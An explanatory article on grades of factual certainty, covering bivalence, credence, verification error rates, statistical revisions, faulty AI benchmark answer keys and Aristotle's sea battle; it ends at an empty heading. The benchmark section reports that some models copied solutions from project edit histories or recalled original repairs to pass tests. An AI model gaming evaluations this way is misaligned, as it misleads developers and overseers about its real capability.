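# Degrees of factual certainty: verified, probable, socially agreed and indeterminate claims

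## What is being graded when a claim is called more or less certain?

Degrees of factual certainty are grades people use to tell others how far to rely on a claim about the world. Fact-checkers, weather services, auditors and engineers who test language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) all give such grades. The simplest scheme has two grades, true and false, but many claims don't fit neatly into either.

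A verified claim has passed a stated check that is reliable enough for the purpose. A probable claim, often a forecast, has evidence that supports some confidence, though clearly short of certainty. A socially agreed claim is true because a group accepts a rule, status or price that makes it true, which is why a ten-euro note is worth ten euros. An indeterminate claim is neither true nor false, because the facts and the meaning of its words together do not settle it.

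The labels "verified", "probable", "socially agreed" and "indeterminate" belong to four different questions, and a single claim can have two or three of them at once. They don't form a single ranking from verified down to indeterminate, although it is natural to read them that way.

### Truth values and confidence

A claim is what someone puts forward as true, usually in a declarative sentence. Someone who says "It rained in Oslo on Tuesday" is making a claim, but someone who only asks whether it rained is not.

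A truth value is what a claim has when it is true or false. The claim that seven is an odd number, for instance, has the value true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth Values* (Shramko and Wansing, 2010) credits the German logician Gottlob Frege with introducing the notion. Frege treated the True and the False as objects that sentences name. Philosophers have since put the term to other uses, and *Truth Values* lists several, among them what a judgement aims at, what a valid inference preserves, and how true a sentence is. The narrow sense defined above is enough for most purposes, though some theories add a third value or let a claim have none.

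Bivalence is the principle that every claim is either true or false, and not both (Woleński, 2013). By bivalence, the claim that a jar holds an even number of rice grains is already true or false, even if nobody has counted them. Morgan (1998), in *Many-valued logics*, describes bivalence as a simplifying assumption of classical logic, and many-valued logics drop it. Frege endorsed the principle but acknowledged in 1892 that some sentences may be neither true nor false.

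The law of excluded middle is similar to bivalence but concerns a compound claim. It holds that "P or not P" is true for any claim P, while bivalence holds that P itself is either true or false. Aristotle's example of a sea battle shows how a person can accept the law but reject bivalence. One half of "There will be a sea battle tomorrow, or there will not" will fit whatever happens, so a person can accept the whole sentence today while thinking that the future is still open and that neither half is true yet.

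Some logics lack both the law of excluded middle and the principle that every claim is either true or false. In the three-valued tables that the American logician Stephen Kleene set out in 1952, the negation of an undecided claim is undecided, and so is an "or" between two undecided claims. "P or not P" is therefore undecided whenever P is. Someone who says "either it's so or it isn't" has stated the law of excluded middle, but it takes a further step to conclude that the claim has a truth value for a grader to find.

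Evidence is anything that bears on whether a claim is true, as a wet pavement bears on whether it rained. Credence is a person's or a model's degree of confidence in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone about to toss a fair coin should have a credence of 0.5 that it will land heads. If the coin has landed but is hidden under a hand, their credence should still be 0.5, although "it landed heads" is now either true or false. Credence belongs to whoever is judging the claim, and two people with different evidence can reasonably have different credences in the same claim.

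### Four examples

The first example is "Riga is in Latvia". Any atlas confirms it.

The second is a forecast that "at least one year from 2026 to 2030 will be warmer than 2024", the warmest year on record so far. On 28 May 2026 the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations' weather agency, put the chance of this at 86 per cent, according to Down To Earth's *Global temperatures at or near record levels for next 5 years* (2026). The figure is based on 250 model projections from 13 institutions, according to The Korea Herald's *Earth is likely to break another heat record*.

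The WMO also gave a 91 per cent chance that at least one year in the same period would pass 1.5 °C above the 1850–1900 average. When one claim entails another, a consistent credence in the second is at least as high as in the first. The year 2024 reached 1.55 °C, so any warmer year also passes 1.5 °C, and the chance of passing 1.5 °C can't be lower than the chance of a year warmer than 2024. The Korea Herald lists the WMO's earlier figures for the 1.5 °C threshold as 66 per cent in 2023, 80 in 2024 and 86 in 2025. Each report covered a new five-year period, so these figures are credences in different claims, and their rise does not show growing confidence in any one of them.

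The third example, "This private company is worth $852 billion", refers to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. On 31 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had closed a funding round with $122 billion of committed capital at a "post money" valuation of $852 billion, which is the value the deal implies for the whole company, including the new money. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026), $35 billion of Amazon's $50 billion commitment to the round depended on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone.

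The $852 billion figure did not last. *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026) reported that by mid-September investors had offered a valuation of $1.2 trillion, while OpenAI thought itself worth $1.5 trillion. On 6 November a first $11 billion came in at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to the single unnamed source in CNA's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*. On 1 December OpenAI was still trying to complete that round and had postponed its stock-market listing to the first half of 2027, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026). The claim about $852 billion therefore needs its date, 31 March 2026.

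In a fourth, invented example, a doctor treats five patients. Three get better, two do not, and the doctor writes, "The patients improved." Most readers will hesitate to call this true, since two patients did not improve. They will hesitate just as much over "The patients didn't improve", since three did. This looks like a truth-value gap, in which neither a sentence nor its negation is true, though theories of indeterminacy differ on how to explain it.

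### Four questions behind the labels

The certainty of a claim involves four questions: how strong the evidence is, whether the event has happened, what makes the claim true, and whether there is an answer at all. Each of the four examples has a different combination of answers.

| | "Riga is in Latvia" | "A year from 2026 to 2030 will be warmer than 2024" | "OpenAI is worth $852 billion" (31 March 2026) | "The patients improved" (three of five did) |
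|---|---|---|---|---|
| How strong is the evidence? | Overwhelming | Good, short of certainty | Strong for the price in the deal | Complete |
| Has the event happened? | Yes, and the state of affairs lasts | Not by September 2026 | Yes, the round closed that day | Yes |
| What makes the claim so? | The city's position, and a border that states accept | Temperatures near the Earth's surface | A price that investors and the company accepted | Five people's health, and what "the patients" means |
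| Is there an answer at all? | Yes | Yes, by early 2031; philosophers dispute whether there is one before the event | Yes, if "worth" means the price in that round | Arguably not |
| Labels | Verified, socially agreed | Probable | Verified, socially agreed | Indeterminate, on verified facts |

The claim in the Riga column, "Riga is in Latvia", is as well checked as any claim about geography, but it is true partly because people agree on it. In 1900 the city stood where it stands now but belonged to the Russian Empire, so the claim was false if "Latvia" means a state. It became true only after people founded that state and others recognised its borders.

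The forecast was still unresolved when WMO's *State of the Climate Update for COP31* (2026) put the average for January to September 2026 at about 1.47 °C above 1850–1900. For 2026 to pass 2024's average of 1.55 °C, the last three months would have to average more than about 1.79 °C, since (12 × 1.55 − 9 × 1.47) ÷ 3 = 1.79. That would be a steep rise, even with the record-strength El Niño that WMO expected by December. El Niño is a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific that tends to raise global temperatures. If 2026 falls short, the forecast still covers four more years.

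Claims can combine these labels in other ways. "OpenAI will list at a value above $1.25 trillion in 2027" is a forecast about a price that will exist only if buyers and sellers accept it, so the claim is both probable and socially agreed if the evidence favours it. "OpenAI's listing will be a success" may also be indeterminate, because the listing could turn out so middling that "success" neither clearly fits nor clearly fails to fit.

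We can test the ladder by adding evidence. Better climate models could move the forecast from 86 per cent to 95, and by 2031 temperature measurements will have settled it. More evidence would not settle "The patients improved", because the doctor already has all five results and a sixth test on each patient would leave the same difficulty. With the company, an investigator who had read every file in September 2026 would have found, if Dina is right, an offer of $1.2 trillion and a hope of $1.5 trillion, but no deal. Evidence helps with only one of the four questions, and the other three need time, an agreement or a more exact sentence.

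### How people judge that something is true

Psychologists have begun to distinguish judgements that people usually lump together when they talk about truth. In *Intuitive Theories of Truth*, Oktar, Handley-Miner and colleagues propose three questions: how people decide whether a statement could be true, whether it is true, and whether to assert it as true. These questions concern how people actually judge, which may differ from how philosophers think they should.

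People are less willing to say that a statement could be true when its subject seems subjective, such as taste in food, or unknowable, such as questions about the divine. Oktar and colleagues draw on three philosophical theories to suggest how people judge whether a statement is true: they may compare it with the world, compare it with what they already believe, or see whether acting on it works. Deciding whether to assert a statement involves other considerations, such as its effect on the listener. "Birds lay eggs" is literally untrue of many birds, but it helps a listener to generalise. "These mushrooms kill" may keep a tourist away from a mushroom that is only mildly poisonous.

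This is a framework for research, not an experimental finding. Its example of two people who share the same evidence but disagree about truth is hypothetical, and Oktar and colleagues do not assume that people go through the three questions in order or even notice them. They cite a 2023 experiment by Handley-Miner and others in which people knew exactly how accurate a statement was, yet reached opposite verdicts on it depending on whether its source meant to deceive or to inform. That result supports the idea that a verdict of "true" can depend on more than accuracy, but it does not test the three-part framework.

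The framework fits the four questions only roughly. Whether a statement could be true is close to whether there is an answer, but people's sense that a matter is unknowable is a poor guide to whether it has one. If someone cooks the rice before anybody counts it, nobody will ever learn whether the number of grains was even, but by bivalence the claim that it was even is still true or false. The question about assertion has no counterpart among the four, and it matters for grading. Three graders might all mark "The patients improved" as wrong for different reasons. One thinks the sentence has no truth value, another thinks it is false because two patients did not improve, and the third thinks it is true enough but misleading in a medical report.

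People who build language models face this problem whenever they check a model against "ground truth", the reference data they treat as correct. Munn, Magee and Arora (2023) object in *Truth machines* that talk of ground truth mixes agreement among people with agreement between a statement and the world. They argue that even an outright lie can count as "accurate" if it matches the data set. Their case study was a model from 2022, but the objection does not depend on how capable a model is. Matching the reference data shows that a statement matches the world only if the data are right. For a price or a border, people's agreement is part of what the data should record.

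### Two ways in which true and false can fall short

The complaint that a true-false framing fails has two readings, and people often slide from one to the other.

On the first reading, bivalence is false because some claims are neither true nor false. A grader who can only mark claims true or false will get these wrong. Of the four examples, "The patients improved" best supports this view, and the forecast may also support it if Aristotle was right about the sea battle. A defender of bivalence could reply that the doctor's sentence is false because two patients did not improve, or that it expresses one of several exact claims, each true or false, without making clear which.

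The second reading is that a true/false mark discards information. A successful defence of bivalence would not answer this complaint, because the information is lost even if every claim is either true or false. Suppose one forecaster gives a credence of 0.55 that a year before 2031 will break the record set in 2024, another gives 0.99, and an evaluator records every credence above 0.5 as "true". Both forecasters get the same credit if the record is broken and the same blame if it isn't, although the second was far more confident in something false. Similarly, "Riga is in Latvia" and "OpenAI is worth $852 billion" would both have been marked "true" on 31 March 2026, and a reader could not have told from the mark that the second would be out of date before the end of the year.

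The two problems also need different repairs. A third mark for "neither" would accommodate the doctor's sentence but leave the two forecasters tied. A space for credence would separate the forecasters, but a grader might be tempted to write 0.6 beside "The patients improved" because three of the five did. That number is the share of patients who improved, not the grader's confidence, since the grader knows all five results. Whether it could be a degree of truth is a separate dispute.

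## When is a claim verified?

Verifying a claim may involve a call to a witness, a second measurement or a program that tests another program's output. Any of these checks can reject a true claim or pass a false one, so a verified claim can still be false.

Fallibilism is the view that a well-supported claim may still be wrong. The term goes back to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. A fallibilist can still treat a claim as settled, meaning they stop checking it and build on it until they find a specific reason for doubt. If the claim is that Riga is in Latvia, an atlas that put it in Estonia would be such a reason. The mere possibility that any atlas might be wrong would not be, because it applies equally to every claim about geography. David Lewis objected in *Elusive Knowledge* (1996) that it sounds contradictory to say that someone knows something but may be wrong about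 it. Fallibilists can answer that it sounds odd because people usually mention a chance of error only when they have a particular error in mind. This dispute is about the word "know", and fact-checkers can do their work without settling it.

### The same check on different claims

Suppose a newsroom's check passes 95 per cent of the true claims that reach it and 10 per cent of the false ones. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a credence on new evidence, gives the probability that a passed claim is true. If p is the share of incoming claims that are true, then

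P(true, given a pass) = 0.95p ÷ (0.95p + 0.10(1 − p)).

If 80 per cent of 1,000 claims are true, the check passes 760 of the 800 true claims and 20 of the 200 false ones, so a passed claim is true with probability 760 ÷ 780, or about 0.97. If only 20 per cent are true, perhaps because the claims come from an anonymous tip line, the check passes 190 of the 200 true claims and 80 of the 800 false ones, and the probability falls to 190 ÷ 270, or about 0.70. About three in ten of the tips the newsroom calls "verified" are then false, even though it did the same work and used the same word in both cases.

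Rejections, by contrast, are more reliable in the second batch. In the first batch, 40 of the 220 rejected claims (about 18 per cent) are true. In the second, only 10 of 730 are, so a rejection there is strong evidence that the claim is false.

The calculation is simpler in odds. A pass multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 0.95 ÷ 0.10, or 9.5, whatever the starting odds. Claims that start at 4 to 1 end at 38 to 1, and claims that start at 1 to 4 end at about 2.4 to 1. Passing a second check with the same error rates would multiply the odds by 9.5 again, raising the probability that a tip is true from 0.70 to about 0.96, but only if the two checks' errors are independent. If two reporters telephone the same misinformed press officer, their checks are not independent and in effect count as one.

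Even reliable verification leaves some errors in a long list of claims. If each of 100 claims is 97 per cent likely to be true, a reader can reasonably rely on any one of them but should still expect about three to be false.

### How much checking is enough?

How thoroughly to check a claim depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Let L be the loss from relying on a claim that turns out false, and G the gain from relying on it if it is true. On average, relying on the claim is worthwhile when the odds that it is true are greater than L ÷ G. At 38 to 1, the better batch is good enough for any use in which the loss from a false claim is less than 38 times the gain from a true one. The tips at 2.4 to 1 might be good enough for deciding whom to telephone next, but they would not be good enough for printing an accusation of theft.

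The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists have to make value judgments as part of their work, because they accept and reject hypotheses. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner contrasted the claim that a drug contains no lethal amount of a poison with the claim that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. People want far better evidence for the first claim, for ethical reasons. Philosophers now call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

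Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject anything. They can report a probability and leave the decision to the people who have to act and who know what is at stake. The same batch of vaccine might go to children or to animals, and no single threshold suits both. Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.97 has accepted that the evidence supports that number, and must have decided that the work behind it was careful enough.

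In a later debate, on pragmatic encroachment, philosophers disagree about whether stakes affect knowledge itself. In the standard example, which Keith DeRose introduced and Jason Stanley adapted, a woman remembers that her bank was open on a recent Saturday and plans to pay in a cheque this Saturday. If little depends on it, many readers agree that she knows the bank will be open. If a closed bank would make her miss a vital payment, many become reluctant to say so, although her memory is no worse. Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath give a reason to take this reluctance seriously. They argue that someone who knows something can rationally act on it. With so much at stake, the woman can't rationally skip phoning the bank to check, so by their argument she doesn't know that it will be open.

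Opponents reply that stakes should change what she does, not what she believes. Her credence might be 0.97 in both cases, and the threshold above already explains why she should telephone in one of them. They can add that encroachment oddly implies she could gain knowledge of the bank's opening hours merely by having someone else pay her bill. Defenders answer that people can't keep an exact credence for everything and reconsider it each time, so they treat most questions as settled, and the stakes bear on whether to treat a question that way.

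The reply about action is right about credence. A bill due on Monday is no evidence about Saturday's opening hours, so it should not change a checker's credence about them. But Rudner is right about the mark. If it reads only "verified" or "not verified", it needs a cut-off, and whoever sets the cut-off has weighed the harm of marking a false claim "verified" against the harm of marking a true one "not verified". A checker who doesn't know what readers will use a claim for can help them by publishing the check and its error rates next to the mark.

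### Official figures and their revisions

Government statistics are among the most carefully checked numbers in public life, and agencies routinely revise them. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates the number of payroll jobs each month from a survey of employers. Once a year it adjusts those estimates to match a nearly complete count, taken mainly from the unemployment-insurance tax records that almost all employers file.

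On 11 February 2026 this benchmark revision lowered the figure for March 2025 from 159,275,000 jobs to 158,377,000, a cut of 898,000, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Without seasonal adjustment, the cut was 862,000, or 0.5 per cent. Over the previous ten years, revisions had averaged 0.2 per cent, up or down, and none had exceeded 0.3 per cent, according to the bureau's *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026).

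A revision of half a per cent to total payroll employment is large relative to job growth. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its figure for jobs added during 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, and a reported gain of 111,000 in January 2025 became a loss of 48,000. The claim that "the United States had between 158 and 160 million payroll jobs in March 2025" is still consistent with the revised figures, but the claim that "payroll employment rose in January 2025" is not. The January claim was weaker even before the revision, because the reported gain was below the roughly 122,000 at which the bureau regards a monthly change as statistically significant.

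The tax count can be wrong too. In September 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2025) estimated that the coming revision would lower the job count by 911,000. It describes the revision as the difference between two independent counts, both subject to error. According to preliminary research, the likely causes were that businesses reported fewer jobs to the tax authorities than to the survey, and that businesses that ignored the survey had fewer jobs than those that answered it.

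Revisions of this size are unusual. Decker, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, finds that payroll survey revisions tend to be small, although they have grown in recent years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' preliminary revision for March 2026 is a cut of only 79,000 (*Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)*, 2026), and the final figure is due in February 2027.

A payroll figure therefore needs two dates, the month it describes and the day the bureau published it. The number of jobs in March 2025 was fixed by the end of that month, but the estimate has since been revised. OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion needed a date for a different reason, which is that the company's price changed.

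### Errors in answer keys

An answer key is a long list of verified claims about which answer to each question is correct. Developers compare language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with such a key. In 2026, several widely used keys turned out to contain many errors.

SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023, tests whether a model can repair a fault in real software from a description of it. Hidden tests run on the repaired code determine whether the repair counts as correct. In 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 tasks, kept 500 and published them as SWE-bench Verified (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). When the best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks.

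OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team confirmed any problem they reported. The reviewers found material flaws in 59.4 per cent of these tasks. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required details that a correct repair could lack. For instance, one task required a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned by name. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests covered features missing from the description, and 5.1 per cent had other faults.

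About 82 of the 138 audited tasks, or 59.4 per cent, were judged faulty. That rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model had trouble with, and faulty tasks are likely to be common among those. The 82 tasks are 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500, which is roughly a lower bound because the audit didn't cover the other 362.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspect. AI agents then investigated each suspect task, and a researcher made the final judgement, finding 200 broken tasks (27.4 per cent of the 731). Separately, five engineers reviewed each suspect task and found 249 broken (34.1 per cent). OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken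 and withdrew its recommendation.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post based on a check of the whole set, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24 per cent, lower than OpenAI's figures. Part of the difference arises because OpenAI also counts tasks whose tests are so lenient that an incomplete repair passes. These make up 4.1 per cent of the benchmark by the agents' count and 9.4 per cent by the engineers'. Without them, OpenAI's two figures drop to roughly 23 and 25 per cent.

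Expert mathematicians peer-reviewed FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. After a second review of a random sample, Epoch AI estimated that about 1 problem in 20 needed correction. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. A human review followed, and the corrected version appeared on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones, together 42 per cent of the original 350.

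Some of the corrected errors in these audits may have been minor, but that is unlikely to explain most of the eightfold difference between 5 and 42 per cent. More likely, the second reviewers missed many of the same errors as the first, as two reporters do when they call the same press officer.

### What a wrong key does to scores

If the answer key rejects the correct answer on a share e of a benchmark's questions, a perfect model scores 1 − e. With a key that is wrong on 4 per cent of questions, it scores 96 per cent, which is roughly the practical ceiling that *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-language model, gives for the benchmark ArabicMMLU. If the 82 flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified rejected every correct repair, a perfect programmer would score 83.6 per cent. The best models had already reached 80.9 per cent.

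An imperfect model can score above the ceiling of 1 − e. The top score on SWE-bench Pro was 80.3 per cent, although about 30 per cent of its tasks were broken. Some broken tasks have lenient tests, but to pass the others a model must guess or recall the behaviour a faulty test checks for. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that the auditors considered almost impossible, and that leading models could reproduce parts of the original repairs from memory. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' edit histories. A score above 1 − e therefore suggests that some of the points did not come from skill.

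As models improve, errors in the answer key account for a growing share of the answers marked wrong. The table is based on the assumptions that the key is wrong on 5 per cent of questions and that the model never gives the same wrong answer as the key.

| Model's real accuracy | Recorded score | Share of recorded errors that are the key's |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76.0% | 21% |
| 95% | 90.3% | 51% |
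| 99% | 94.1% | 84% |
| 100% | 95.0% | 100% |

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports an audit of ImageNet-Hard, a set of photographs that are difficult to classify. For the five most accurate models, 31 to 37 per cent of recorded errors fell on images that the audit's judges considered mislabelled. The best score rose from 42.5 to 53.0 per cent when either the original or the corrected label counted as right, though no score could fall under that rule.

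Errors in an answer key most affect comparisons between top models whose scores are close. Suppose the key is wrong on 10 of 100 questions. On the 90 questions with a correct key, model A is right 98 per cent of the time and model B 96 per cent, so they score 88.2 and 86.4 points. On the other ten, A gives the key's wrong answer 5 per cent of the time and B 25 per cent, which adds 0.5 and 2.5 points. B now leads by 88.9 to 88.7, although A is better on both sets of questions. A longer test with the same share of errors in its key would give the same wrong ranking with more precision.

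Models differ in how often they agree with wrong answer keys. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, examined 114 models on seven benchmarks. One reward model, a model that scores other models' answers during training, agreed with 78 per cent of the keys they had identified as wrong, against 38 per cent for its peers. They suspect that its training data overlapped with the benchmarks or that its developers had tuned it to them, but they can't distinguish between these explanations with their data. Wrong keys don't always change a model ranking much. Epoch AI's corrections to FrontierMath raised scores but left the order of the models broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

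### Checking the key

Land and Bikel found suspect answer keys by looking at which models disagree with them. On a sound question, stronger models match the key more often than weaker ones. If the stronger models match it less often, the key is probably at fault. Another language model, GPT-5.4, judged the key wrong or debatable for 81 per cent of the questions this method flagged and 3 per cent of the rest. It based these judgements on the responses of several strong models, so the percentages partly measure how far strong models agree with one another.

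Most auditors start from questions that models get wrong. This makes sense by Bayes' rule, because wrong answer keys are more common among these questions, so a flag is more likely to be correct. However, auditors then miss wrong keys that models happen to match. *Jais 3* acknowledges this limit in its own audit of Arabic benchmarks, which removed 3,634 of 69,168 questions. The share removed ranged from 0.6 per cent of one benchmark to 18.2 per cent of another. Corrections found this way mostly raise scores, because the auditors checked only questions on which models lost points.

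The same caution applies to a benchmark on word meanings in which models flagged suspicious labels and human experts decided on them. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 gained 190 points and lost 5 on the 211 labels that the experts changed. The model can't have memorised the new labels, because they did not exist when it was trained. But some gain was to be expected, because the experts saw these questions only after models had disputed the old labels.

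Better checking will not correct every answer key, because some questions have no single right answer. The questions that Land and Bikel flagged include some with two identical options, some whose answer depends on an unstated convention, and some that ask which of two equally good replies is better. An auditor can delete such a question or accept several answers to it.

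## Is a forecast true or false, and how is it judged?

An evaluator can't write an answer key for a question about next year because nobody knows the answer yet. When the WMO forecast a year warmer than 2024, it had no temperature record to check the forecast against. Philosophers call a claim about something that may or may not happen a future contingent, and they have disagreed since antiquity about whether it is already true or false when someone makes it. Forecasters grade such claims every day with methods that don't depend on settling that disagreement.

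### Aristotle's sea battle

Aristotle's argument in chapter 9 of *On Interpretation* has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Every claim is either true or false, including "There will be a sea battle tomorrow".
2. If that claim is true today, the battle cannot fail to happen.
3. If it is false today, the battle cannot happen.
4. So the battle is either unavoidable or impossible.

The argument applies to any other event, so if it is sound, nothing happens by chance. Aristotle thought this absurd, because people would then have no reason to deliberate or take trouble over anything, yet their deliberation plainly affects what happens. His example of an event that could go either way was a coat, which may be cut in half or may wear out first.

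The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one of them. On the usual reading, Aristotle rejected the first premise for future contingents. He wrote that one of two opposed predictions "may indeed be more likely to be true than the other" (Internet Classics Archive translation), but that neither is yet actually true or false. The text allows another reading, because just before this he wrote that one of the two must be true and the other false, although we can't say which.

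Most of the later dispute is about the second premise, which is easy to confuse with an obvious truth. It is necessarily true that if a parcel weighs three kilos, it weighs more than two. It does not follow that the parcel had to weigh more than two kilos, since the sender could have taken something out. Similarly, it is necessarily true that if "There will be a sea battle" is true, there will be a sea battle, but this does not make the battle itself necessary.

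Medieval logicians knew a better argument for the second premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Future Contingents* takes it from Richard Lavenham, who wrote around 1380. If there will be a battle tomorrow, then it was true yesterday that there would be a battle in two days. Nobody can change the past, so nobody can now change the fact that this was true yesterday, and therefore nobody can prevent the battle.

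Lavenham accepted William of Ockham's earlier reply to this, which was that some facts are about yesterday only in their grammar. "The lottery ticket Anna bought yesterday is the winning one" mentions yesterday, but it depends on tomorrow's draw, so the past being fixed does not settle whether it is true. Critics answer that if a prediction was true yesterday, something must have made it true then, and that thing is now as fixed as the rest of the past.

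Whether the second premise is true also depends on what "will" means. If "there will be a battle" means that a battle happens in every future still possible, then its truth makes the battle unavoidable. The Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz thought that determinism follows if statements about contingent future events are already true or false. The philosopher Susan Haack argued that it does not. *On Jan Łukasiewicz's many-valued logic and his criticism of determinism* replies that Łukasiewicz was using "will" in this strong sense. The everyday sense seems weaker, since someone who says that it will be sunny in London tomorrow means more than "it may be" and less than "it must be".

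### Four answers

One response, known as Ockhamism, keeps bivalence and rejects the second and third premises. The claim about the battle is true today if a battle takes place tomorrow and false if none does. Nobody knows which, and the admirals can still call the battle off. This fits how people talk about predictions after the event. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Future Contingents*, Rob tells Bob halfway through a race that a horse called Frisco will win. When Frisco wins, Bob tells Rob he was right, without meaning that Frisco was bound to win.

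A drawback of Ockhamism is that it has to single out one possible future before it happens. MacFarlane, in *Future Contingents and Relative Truth*, compares this to drawing a thin red line along one branch of a tree. He objects that the other branches are then possible only in the sense that we don't know which branch is red. An Ockhamist can reply that "will not happen" still differs from "cannot happen", but it remains hard to say which present fact makes one branch the red one.

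Jan Łukasiewicz instead gave future contingents a third truth value, in a logic he published in 1921. His example was the claim that he would be in Warsaw at noon on 21 December of the following year. He reasoned that if the claim were already true, his presence would be necessary, and if it were already false, impossible. He took his presence to be neither necessary nor impossible, so he gave the claim the value ½, between 0 for false and 1 for true. "Not p" has the value 1 minus the value of p, so the negation of an undecided claim also has the value ½. The table shows the other connectives, as in the Open Logic Project's *Łukasiewicz logic*.

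| p | q | p and q | p or q | if p then q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| ½ | 1 | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | ½ | 0 | ½ | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A statement joined by "and" takes the lower of its two parts' values, and one joined by "or" takes the higher. So "p or not p" gets only ½ when p is undecided, as it does in Kleene's later tables. This is a drawback of the third value, because "There will be a sea battle tomorrow or there will not" comes out undecided although no possible future makes it false. The same happens to "There will be a sea battle tomorrow and there will not", which no possible future makes true.

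The logician Arthur Prior pointed out in 1953 that a different truth table would not help. Suppose that "There will be a sea battle" and "There will be an eclipse" both have the value ½. Their negations then also share a value. Any table that uses only these values must therefore give "battle or no battle" the same value as "battle or no eclipse", even though only the first is certain.

Łukasiewicz accepted the loss of "p or not p" but wanted to keep "if p then p", so he assigned the value 1 to a conditional between two undecided claims. His tables differ from Kleene's only in this entry. It also makes "If there is a sea battle tomorrow, there will be an eclipse" true whenever both events are undecided.

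The table gives the value ½ to any undecided forecast, whether its chance is 86 per cent or 5 per cent, so ½ is not a credence of 0.5. For example, before someone tosses two fair coins, the table gives ½ to "the first lands heads and the second lands heads", but a reasonable credence that both will land heads is 0.25.

Richmond Thomason proposed a rule that avoids the trouble with "or". A forecast is true if it holds in every future still open, false if it holds in none, and otherwise neither. The claim about the battle holds in only some open futures, so it is neither true nor false. But "There will be a battle or there will not" holds in all of them, so it is true. This technique is called supervaluation. Philosophers also apply it to vague words, replacing the open futures with the different ways of making a word exact.

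Thomason's rule creates a problem after the event. Frisco might have lost, so under the rule Rob's prediction was neither true nor false when he made it. Bob is therefore mistaken when he says at the finish that it was true.

MacFarlane tries to keep both judgements, that the forecast has no truth value today and that it will turn out to have been true. Suppose Jake says on Monday that there will be a sea battle on Tuesday, and during the battle Sally tells him he was right. Under MacFarlane's rule, whether Jake's claim is true depends only on the possible futures that run through both the moment of speaking and the moment of judging. For someone judging on Monday, some of these futures contain a battle and others don't, so the claim is neither true nor false. When Sally judges the same claim on Tuesday, only futures with a battle remain, so it is true.

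The drawback is that the claim no longer has a permanent truth value. Gareth Evans had objected that, on views of this kind, a speaker would not know what to aim at. If a statement is correct by Tuesday's standard but not by Monday's, should Jake make it? MacFarlane answers that anyone who makes an assertion takes on a duty to defend it when challenged or else withdraw it. This meets Evans's objection but has an odd result. If someone proves on Monday that the battle is still undecided, Jake has to withdraw his prediction, though on Tuesday he could have defended it by pointing at the ships. A forecaster who had said "70 per cent" would not have to withdraw the forecast in the face of such a proof.

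### Why forecasters need not choose

Advocates of all four answers can agree on Tuesday evening about whether a battle took place, and a forecasting tournament needs only that agreement to score forecasts. The organiser publishes a question and collects credences. At the deadline, the organiser records 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, then compares each credence with that number. The score doesn't depend on the forecast's truth value on Monday.

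The dispute affects how to read a credence. Someone who accepts Thomason's rule and thinks that the battle is undecided is certain that "There will be a sea battle tomorrow" is not true today. If a credence measured confidence that a sentence is true now, this person would have to give every undecided event a credence of 0. A forecast of 0.7 therefore has to express confidence that the battle will happen.

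In practice, vague wording makes forecasts harder to judge than the unsettled future does. If two patrol boats exchange warning shots, people who bet on a "sea battle" will argue about who won the bet. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* complains that the rules for settling questions get exploited in prediction markets, where people bet on events. Waiting for the outcome also has limits, since nobody can wait decades for a company's forecast cash flow to come in before judging its valuation.

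### A score that rewards honesty

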